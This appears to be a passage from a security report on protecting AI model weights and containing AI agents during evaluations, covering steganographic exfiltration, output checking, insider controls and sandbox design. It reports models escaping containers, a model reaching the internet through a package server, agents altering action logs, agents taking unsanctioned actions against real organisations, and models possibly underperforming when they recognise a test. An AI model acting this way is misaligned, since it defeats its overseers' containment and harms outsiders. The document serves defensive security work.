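A cap on outbound data also does not work for public services. If 100 million people each received 30 kilobytes of text a day, the total would be 3 terabytes. Brown and colleagues use the example of a model with 1.8 trillion weights, which takes up 3.6 terabytes. A cap high enough to serve those customers would allow about 83% of that model to be copied out every day.

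A thief couldn't use all of that capacity, because the company can check that outgoing data looks like ordinary answers. The thief would have to use steganography, which hides data inside innocent-looking content. For example, a thief who controls the server could encode bits in the choice between two equally natural words, then collect the answers through fake customer accounts. Brown and colleagues assume that hidden data could make up at most a tenth of each answer and a thief could run at most 200,000 accounts without arousing suspicion. The times below are based on those upper limits.

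| What each user receives daily | Time to steal the full weights | Time if compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |

The last column assumes extreme compression, which would probably make the stolen model somewhat less capable. Still, the type of output makes more difference than anything else in the table. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the systems that generate images and speech physically separate from the servers that hold the language model's weights, so that the link out of those servers only has to carry text.

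Slow copying also gives the defender more time to notice. If the chance of detection is *p* each day, a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1 percent, reasoning that a careful thief would keep it low. The 16-year theft would then succeed about once in 400 attempts, and the 6-month theft 83 percent of the time. Both results depend on the 0.1 percent figure, which is a guess, and in reality the risk of detection would rise if the thief worked faster.

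#### Checking the answers

The company can also reduce the share of its traffic that a thief can use. Rinberg and colleagues' method relies on how a language model picks tokens. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens. A thief who hides data by changing the tokens will cause mismatches.

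The scheme uses a separate, well-isolated server to rerun the model on outgoing answers and look for such mismatches. A model can check a finished text in one pass, typically three to ten times faster than it could write it. Some mismatches occur only because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, and a thief can hide data among them. On an open model with 30 billion weights, the scheme reduced the thief's capacity to smuggle out data to less than 0.5 percent of the original. For a 1-terabyte model sending out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the minimum time to steal the weights would rise from about one day to more than 200 days.

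That is a large gain, but compressing the weights sixteenfold would cut the 200 days to under two weeks. Rinberg and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 30 billion weights. Their method also can't catch a model that reveals its own weights as intended behavior, because the second computer would produce the same text.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes the checks easier to use. Its statistical test can run after every response for as long as the service operates, while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the company chooses. In trials on four models, it quickly caught every thief who did not know the seed. Some who did know it went undetected for at least 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, so this is a poor way to steal weights.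 But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps on a stolen drive, could use the key to decrypt it.

### Keeping weights encrypted on the chip

Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit. But a processor can only compute with unencrypted weights, and anyone who controls the computer's operating system can usually read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use and proves which code is handling it.

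The SL5 design protects weights mainly at the accelerator, the specialized chip that does most of an AI model's calculations. Weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the rest of the computer from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, runs its calculations and encrypts the results before restoring access. When many accelerators work together, they encrypt the data they exchange. An intruder with full control of the surrounding computer would see only encrypted data.

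The owner of the weights needs to know that a machine really works this way before sending them to it. The proof is called attestation, and it has four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint with a protected key.
4. The owner's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version, and only then releases the data.

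A machine with altered firmware would produce the wrong fingerprint, and a fake chip could not produce a valid signature. These checks work even if the owner of the weights distrusts the operating system and the people who run it, so they would be useful on rented machines.

Current products fall short of the design. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor, so the accelerator can't guarantee either on its own. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. That may be reasonable for an ordinary customer who trusts the data center, but a state might bribe a technician or tamper with a shipment. Researchers have published successful attacks on several kinds of trusted hardware, so a company shouldn't rely on such hardware as the only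 barrier around the weights. The SL5 Standard calls for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the chip's computing cores and memory.

Even perfect hardware of this kind would not solve the composition problem, because an attestation shows which code is running, not what someone could do with it. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator doesn't have to trust the main processor and uses its own firmware to verify the sequence of tasks. Chipmakers take years to turn such ideas into products, and the standard lists whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time as an open question. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the areas they considered, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

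### Imitating a model from its answers

None of these controls stops distillation, in which a competitor buys access to a model, collects its answers and trains another model on them. Distillation can transfer valuable abilities without copying the weights, although in the research that Brown and colleagues cite, the imitations usually performed significantly worse than the originals. It uses the same access that a commercial service has to give its customers.

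Distillation also needs little data. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk abilities such as hacking. At 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts would total 1 gigabyte, which could leave in 28 hours even under a cap of 10 kilobytes a second. Actual campaigns have been far larger. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that seven Chinese AI companies have carried out such attacks since February 2026. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

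The main technical defense is to make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase the remarks Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. Other models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company calls these defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

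Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as distillation and other ways of getting at a model's abilities become more expensive. That would lead to more attempts to get past the controls that protect the weights.

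## Access rights, vetting and two-person approval

Some people need to get past the barriers around model weights to do their jobs, including those who approve the code that runs in the enclave, hold the encryption keys, or carry the drive when a copy has to move to another site. They can reach the weights without a zero-day exploit, so companies try to limit how many people have this access, vet them, and make it hard for any of them to act alone.

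### Who gets access, and for how long

Need-to-know applies least privilege to information. A person sees only what their current work requires, even if the company trusts them with equally sensitive material elsewhere. For example, a researcher working on one model would have no access to the weights of another.

The duration of access also matters, because an account with standing access can reach the weights at any hour, whether or not its owner is working on them. With temporary access, the owner submits a request, and the system grants access for a few hours and then revokes it automatically. If 100 engineers each need the weights for 5 hours a month, standing access leaves 100 × 720 = 72,000 account-hours a month in which a stolen password would work at once, while temporary access leaves 500. Temporary access protects mainly against outsiders, because a dishonest engineer can request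 access and copy the weights during those hours.

Anthropic reduced the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, as part of the security effort it began in April 2026. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the reduction was.

Automated accounts are easy to overlook when somebody leaves. The company closes the person's login and collects their laptop, but a script they wrote may still hold a working key. Removing access is an engineering control if closing the personnel record automatically disables every login and key, and a procedural control if a manager has to remember to email the IT department. Neither control can recover what the person has already copied.

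Insider-threat programs try to catch problems earlier. The SL5 Standard calls for a single program that coordinates information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security, so that a warning in one department reaches the others. The program should also suspend a person's access when signs of risk justify it. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on notes that some insider crimes follow visible problems at work, such as long-running conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using personnel records to look for such problems raises serious privacy concerns. Most unhappy employees never steal anything, so these records are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for establishing guilt.

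### How two-person approval works

A written rule can require an engineer to get a colleague's agreement before copying weights to another site, but the engineer's account can still run the command without that agreement. The rule may therefore prevent a hasty mistake but not a deliberate theft.

When software enforces the rule, no single account has the power to run the command:

1. The engineer files a request naming the file, the destination and the reason.
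2. The system checks that the proposed approver is a different person and is on the list of approvers.
3. The approver logs in separately and sees the exact operation.
4. If the approver agrees, the system permits that one operation for a limited time and records both names.

Under two-person approval, a thief needs an accomplice, a second person's credentials, or control of the approval system. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers could add a false account and use it to approve a request, so changes to the list also need two people's approval.

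Splitting the encryption key prevents an administrator from bypassing two-person approval. The company stores the weights in encrypted form, and nobody holds the whole key. In the simplest version, a computer generates a random string of bits as long as the key and gives it to the first person. The second person gets another string, with a 0 wherever the key and the random string agree and a 1 wherever they differ. Neither string alone contains any information about the key, but combining the two reproduces it exactly.

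That version locks everyone out if one holder loses a string. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any two of three people recover the key. It hides the key as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis. For a toy example, let the key be 7, choose a random slope of 3, and do the arithmetic so that numbers wrap around at 11, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and the three people receive these points:

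| Holder | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share, after wrapping at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Any two points determine the line, and the key is the line's value at *x* = 0. The first holder knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). This reveals nothing about the key, because exactly one slope fits each of the 11 possible keys. Real keys are numbers of up to 78 digits, so guessing one is infeasible.

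The SL5 Standard lets companies enforce two-person approval with either approval software or split keys. Companies decide which operations need two people, but the standard emphasizes those involving protected models or their encryption keys. Operations on weights need at least one approver from the most heavily vetted group of staff.

Neither splitting a key nor requiring two-person approval protects weights at every moment. The pieces of a split key have to be combined on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep the complete key, so this should happen inside protected hardware. Two-person approval is practical for exporting a copy of the weights or changing a key, but much less so for everyday use, because a service that answers customers day and night can't wait for two people each time it uses the weights.

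Two approvers can collude, so NIST suggests rotating approval duties among staff. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of delaying a response when safety requires immediate action. A sensible design would therefore require two people to release weights but let one person cut off access to them.

The same idea applies to rooms. Under a rule called two-person presence, nobody may be alone in the most sensitive areas. Anyone there without the highest vetting level, including suppliers' technicians, must also be escorted at all times by someone who has it, and the company logs what the escorted person does.

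### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Standard gives every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. (RAND's SL1 to SL5 describe how well a company is defended.) Everyone completes a background disclosure modeled on the SF-86, the US government's form for security clearances, but the company may use only sources it can lawfully access.

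| Level | What the person agrees to | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A nondisclosure agreement and monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Disclosure form, closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel and acknowledging two-person approval | Adds interviews with the person and with references |
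| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on the most protected systems |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also repeats it whenever someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises a concern. The five-month difference between the two schedules is small, so most of the extra protection at SenL-5 has to come from the interviews and the monitoring.

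Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but they doubt that it is enough. The first open question in their standard is whether private vetting can suffice at SL5. A company can interview a candidate's references, but it can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign service. It also can't simply buy clearances, because a US agency has to sponsor each one and the person has to need access to classified information, according to a RAND guide to government vetting. Other open questions include how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring privacy law allows in California, where several leading AI companies are based.

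The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a working draft of a revision, describes vetting staff either through the private levels or through a formal partnership in which the government investigates them. It considers the partnership stronger but says it may need new legal authority. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a proposed national program. Until something like that exists, two-person approval has to make up for some of the weakness in vetting, which is one of the reasons the standard gives for requiring it.

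### Cases at Google and xAI

The following cases show how access controls have worked on AI companies' secrets other than model weights. None is a confirmed theft of weights.

Google had many of these controls when Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began taking its files. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists badge readers, two-factor logins, logs of file transfers, software that detected data leaving the network, and automatic limits on access from China. Google also trained its staff to protect trade secrets, and its employment agreement prohibited outside work that conflicted with its business.

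According to the indictment, Ding copied material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. He allegedly took more than 1,000 files this way from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors said the method helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer looked like the original documents.

In December 2023 Google noticed a later batch of uploads, which Ding had made from China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google left his access in place until about December 29, when it suspended him after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Its logs had recorded earlier uploads starting 19 months before, but nobody had acted on them, and Google found them only when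 it searched his network history after the suspension.

Investigators also found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, so a badge scan alone does not prove that the badge's owner is present.

A jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files concerned Google's chips and data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he took more than 2,000 pages and downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he downloaded them after signing the statement, which shows that a signature does little to restrain someone who is already lying.

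In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

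Prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose jobs required them, but Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The conviction doesn't settle how well Google restricted access, because the law requires only that a company take reasonable measures to protect its secrets. If the lawyers' figure is right, the need-to-know policy barely limited access to those documents.

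Ding's method would have been harder to use on weights, because a terabyte of data is too large to paste into a notes application. But a weight custodian's job would provide legitimate access, as Ding's did.

The facts in xAI's case are much less settled. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, over trade secrets in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. On June 15, 2026, a judge permanently dismissed the suit against OpenAI. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets (Konduparty, 2026).

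That ruling did not decide whether Li took anything or which of xAI's internal controls, if any, he got around. xAI's claim against him remains an allegation. If it is true, xAI was left with legal remedies, which can punish copying or forbid use of the copied material but can't prevent the copying.

### Wide access at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had long worried about how much information was open inside the company. According to the account in The Indian Express, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Will DePue, a former researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

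OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also said that it invests heavily in defenses against insiders, criminals and states. The two accounts can both be true, because a company can restrict access to its weights and still let most engineers read much about how it makes them.

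Wide access also helps outside attackers, because any employee's account becomes worth stealing. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. The attack took less than 72 hours and cost under $3,000 in AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). OpenAI paid the researchers a $6,500 reward and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

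In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Staff had found a recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe it had been there for about two days. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports the allegation that on October 5 a camera filmed Alfozan entering the room, which he was not authorized to enter, and checking behind the television. If so, the restriction on the room did not keep him out, but the camera and the staff who found the recorder helped uncover the alleged recording attempt.

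Prosecutors also say that Alfozan used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, his home country. Such a tool can help users quickly find information that loose permissions expose, so it needs to enforce need-to-know limits for each user.

Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. The authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government took part. Alfozan pleaded not guilty. A judge later released him on a $1 million bond, and the trial should begin in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). A microphone could pick up conversations that reveal who controls a model's weights, though it can't record the weights themselves.

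### Entry through a supplier

Access rights also extend to a developer's software suppliers. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's business systems through flaws in third-party sales and administration programs. Its researchers had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. When they directed their AI agents at the suppliers' programs, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages about advanced models in less than 12 hours, according to Inc. Russia, which cites the Washington Post.

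Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and data, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

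The companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the rules of its reward program by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have a stake in how the story is told, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and concluded that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

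According to Anthropic, the weak control was its management of suppliers' access, and the separation between business systems and model weights held. The separation mattered more than the quick response, because 12 hours was enough time to read the salaries. Slack was on the exposed side of that separation, which is less reassuring because messages about models can help a thief decide whom to approach or which system to attack next.

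### AI agents with staff credentials

An AI agent working for an employee may log in as that employee. The agent can then reach everything the employee can, and the company's records may not show which of them acted. The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own account, temporary access to only what its task requires, and a named person responsible for it.

By April 2026, Anthropic had found that traditional approaches to access and monitoring were no longer adequate for its internal use of agents. It now confines its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or has classifiers check their actions, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. In August, it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

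Agents can also undermine two-person approval. An agent that controls an approver's open session may be able to give the approval itself, and if it works for both approvers, one fault or malicious instruction could produce both approvals. The second approval should therefore require something no agent can operate, such as a physical security key that a person has to touch. For the same reason, the pieces of a split key should not be kept on computers where agents run.

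The first draft of the SL5 Standard contains no measures specific to misaligned models. It relies on the overlap with its defenses against states.

### Outside evaluators who need the weights

Most outside testers don't need a copy of the weights because they can send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Anthropic's August 2026 guidance for hacking tests assumes this arrangement and tells testers to keep the model's API keys outside the test environment, where the model can't reach them.

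Some evaluations require more access than the ability to send a model requests. Researchers who study a model's internal workings have to see its calculations, and often how its output would change if each weight changed slightly. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue in an opinion piece that testing through requests alone is too shallow for a good audit, but handing over weights invites leaks. They point to the two leaks that RAND counted. Meta's model leaked a week after the company announced a gradual release to researchers and partners. Mistral had reportedly shared its model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Both developers had given the weights to people they trusted and then depended on the recipients' security.

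As an alternative, Volkov and colleagues propose a locked-down laptop that serves only as a screen and keyboard for the developer's servers, with no working USB port or printer. An evaluator could still photograph the screen. But if each screen showed 4 kilobytes of data, a 1-terabyte model would fill 250 million screens, and photographing them all at one per second would take about eight years.

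They also suggest secure reading rooms, where evaluators hand in their phones at the door and armed guards protect the building. This is safer but less convenient, and they leave open whether it would slow the work by 20 percent or tenfold. In either arrangement the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer could see what the evaluators were looking for. Evaluators whose job is to find the developer's mistakes may reasonably want limits on what the developer can see.

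## Technical containment of evaluation environments

An outside tester who sends requests to a model on the developer's servers never holds its weights, but the model can still do harm through the commands it writes. In most tests of AI agents, the model runs on servers outside the sandbox. A control program runs the model's commands inside the sandbox and sends back the results. The sandbox confines these commands, which could otherwise reach someone else's computer.

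*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), presents software for sandboxing evaluations and divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model may use, what separates its code from the host (the machine that runs the sandbox), and what the code can reach over a network. Credentials and logs also need protection.

### Containers and virtual machines

The usual sandbox is a container, which gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel with every other container. A program that takes over the host's kernel controls the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and to escape, a program that takes it over would also have to defeat the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

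METR, a research organization that tests AI models, offers both kinds on its evaluation platform, as well as gVisor, a compromise between the two. The table draws on METR's *Isolation Levels*.

| Sandbox | Kernel that the model's code reaches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's own | One kernel flaw can expose the host |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host | No access to graphics processors (GPUs), which many AI tasks need |
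| Micro-VM, a small virtual machine | Its own | No GPUs, and some older or low-level programs fail |

Containers are a weak barrier against current models. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes 18 tasks in which a model had to read a file outside its container. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped its container was still confined. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 56 percent of attempts. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, though with a token budget 40 times as large.

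The researchers put a known weakness into every task, so these results don't show that a model can escape from every container. But the easier weaknesses were ordinary configuration mistakes that busy engineers make. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain container isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it. Their benchmark excluded attacks on the hypervisor, so it doesn't measure how much safety the virtual machine adds.

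### The network boundary

A sandbox should start with no network access and gain only what the test needs. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a default in which a new sandbox can only look up internal addresses and contact other parts of the same test. At METR's "strict" level, the person who sets up the tests names every outside host that the sandbox may contact, and an individual task can't add to the list. If the platform can't apply one of the strict controls, it doesn't start the test. This is a good design because a test with a weakened boundary would otherwise look like any other test. The strict level applies only if someone chooses it or the platform's operator has made it the default.

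The filter has to run outside the sandbox, because the model's code may gain control of everything inside. In METR's most restricted virtual machines, even a program with administrator rights can't widen its network access.

An allow-list can also limit what the sandbox sends to a permitted host. For hosts on the list, METR's standard filter accepts only requests that read data, with an exception that lets the sandbox download code from the main code-hosting sites but not upload any. This blocks ordinary uploads, but data can still leak through the web address in a request.

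### Credentials and logs

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) warns that weak credentials can provide another way out of a strongly isolated network. Credentials are safest when they never enter the sandbox. On METR's platform, the filter can add a password or access token after an approved request leaves the sandbox, so the model's code cannot read it. The code can still do whatever the approved requests allow, so the account behind the credential should have few permissions. Each run should also have its own credentials. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one login for their package server.

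Logs are trustworthy only if the model's code can't change them. In the July incident, agents altered some action logs they had access to, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports no successful edits to the source record behind the transcripts.

Complete logging can slow a system down. METR's record of network requests is "best effort" and may lose entries. But on METR's most restricted virtual machines, a program can't start until the system has recorded it, and the machine halts if it loses a record. In one METR measurement, this cut the rate at which a simple loop could start programs from about 410 a second to 35. The slowdown was much smaller when many programs ran in parallel.

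### How a permitted service becomes a way out

A sandbox that is blocked from the internet may still be able to reach it through a permitted service that has its own connection. For example, a firewall may block a sandbox's direct internet access but let it contact a package server, which supplies software and downloads packages that it doesn't yet have from the internet. If the model's code can make the server send requests on its behalf, the model can reach the internet indirectly. In July 2026, OpenAI's network controls blocked a model's direct connection, and the model then got out through the package server.

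The operators could change the package server in several ways:

| Package server | Route to the internet | Route between test runs | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, accepts uploads | Possible through the server | Yes, through stored files | Nothing |
| Connected, read-only | Still possible through the server | Much narrower | Uploads |
| Disconnected, accepts uploads | None through the server | Yes, through stored files | Packages that nobody stocked in advance |
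| Disconnected, read-only | None through the server | Very narrow | Uploads and unstocked packages |
| Removed | None | None | Every package not already in the sandbox |

Making the package server read-only limits what the sandbox can store on it but leaves its internet connection in place, and a request for a missing package may still cause the server to use that connection. Cutting the connection removes this route even if the model's code takes over the server completely. Staff then have to choose the packages in advance and carry in updates.

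A server with no outside connection can still be dangerous if it can reach an internal service that has one. Operators therefore have to trace every chain of services to its end. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* recommends mapping every component that the sandbox can reach, including shared caches, test schedulers and the logging system. A log collector outside the sandbox protects the records, but it is also one more machine that receives data from the model's code.

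The third column matters because a message left by one run can help the next. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that a single shared server both connected OpenAI's sandboxes to each other and gave them a way out. Storage that outlasts a run can carry messages even when no network is reachable. METR gives each attempt a fresh container and disk and destroys them afterward, so no storage inside the sandbox persists between attempts. Any shared service outside the sandbox needs the same reset.

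Removing services also reduces the number of programs that must be free of flaws. If, for example, each service has an independent 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that a model could use to get out, the chance that at least one service has such a flaw is about 10 percent with five services (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 4 percent with two.

### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by requiring virtual-machine sandboxes for all workloads in the affected research environment, initially blocking all outbound access from them, and removing the package server. In August it set out a longer-term architecture that assumes a model may take over any single workload, service or machine.

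OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in a virtual-machine sandbox. Separate controls restrict the code's network access at the sandbox and at the cluster, the larger group of computers to which the sandbox belongs. Code that escapes the virtual machine should therefore still face the cluster's controls. OpenAI intends there to be "minimal, if any, paths outward" even if a whole cluster is compromised.

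Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce the environment's network limits. Further controls should prevent a workload, or a service that a model has taken over, from changing its own boundary or opening a new outbound route. Otherwise, a model that gained administrator rights could rewrite the rules that contain it.

OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. Technical controls block high-risk workloads from direct and indirect internet access. When a test needs web content, these workloads may use only a service that supplies cached copies. Other research workloads can get permission to fetch live pages through the same service. At least part of it is therefore presumably connected to the internet, which would make it the most important shared service to harden.

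The design addresses the weakness that mattered most in July, since a flaw in one supporting service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Its strength depends on how independent the layers are. If one administrator account could edit both sets of network rules, an attacker who stole that account could defeat both layers at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

Outsiders have little evidence about how well the new system works. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the planned fixes. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some workloads were slowly resuming under the new controls while others needed further upgrades. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors work inside AI companies and test, for example, whether an agent that takes over a workload can reach the internet or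 other internal networks. It acknowledges that developers may be reluctant, because the details of a sandbox would also help an attacker.

### Anthropic's default for hacking tests

Anthropic's simpler default is to run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the API of the model under test, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox. Anthropic asks this of every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and says it follows the same practices internally. Before the 2026 incidents, it relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment itself.

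A sandbox needs a connection to the model's API only if the program that calls the model runs inside the sandbox. METR runs that program outside, so its sandboxes contain neither an API key nor the API's address.

The model's interface can also provide an indirect route out of the sandbox. Some companies include web search or code execution that runs on their own servers, which the sandbox's network rules don't govern. A sandbox could follow Anthropic's rule exactly and still let the model search the web if nobody had switched off the search tool. METR tells testers to treat such tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them.

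The interface can also reveal too much. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was. They had blocked all outside access except to language models, and the agent held only dummy keys. One request to the interface returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which the agent worked out a timeline of AISI's research. The relay should therefore accept only the requests the test needs.

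After the incidents, Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal tests for escapes. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none led to a breach of systems outside the sandbox. It has since moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to environments with stronger isolation.

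### Isolation and realism

Isolation can make a test more accurate. *RecreationWorld* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software. An agent with internet access could copy the original source code instead, so *RecreationWorld* discards any run that fails an isolation check, because its score would be invalid.

Hacking tests are harder to isolate without distorting the result. A human attacker can read documentation, download tools and study the target's public website. A model without these resources may look less capable than it is, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards. Strong isolation can also change how a network appears to the model. In one of METR's setups, the filter accepts each connection before contacting the destination, so a port scan finds every port open (ports are the numbered endpoints a computer uses for network connections). A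 model that relies on such scans would do badly for reasons unrelated to its skill.

The model may also notice that it is in a test. OpenClaw identified AISI by name and inferred an employee's full name. After the researchers tightened the sandbox, it repeatedly found new ways to recover the same facts. Removing every clue may not help, since an unusually empty environment is itself a clue. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform.

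Testers can choose among four broad arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Skills that need only the supplied files and tools | May understate ability |
| Simulated internet | Long attacks on invented organizations | Takes work to build and may be unconvincing |
| Cached content | Tasks that need documentation or software packages | Pages may be missing or out of date, and the cache is a shared service |
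| Live access | Nearly everything an outside attacker could do | The model can harm real people |

Simulations vary in how much of them is real. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are mock networks where a model can attack working software. In one set of experiments, Anthropic instead had a second language model invent the result of every command. No command ran, so the tested model couldn't affect a real system. This method is suitable for studying what a model would try to do, but it can't show whether an attack would work. A cyber range can show that, but it needs a closed network, or the model may attack a real company that it mistakes for part of the exercise.

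Live internet access removes most of the network boundary by design. AISI had allowed it in hacking tests so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. No agent escaped its virtual machine or tried to, and none needed to because the internet connection was already open.

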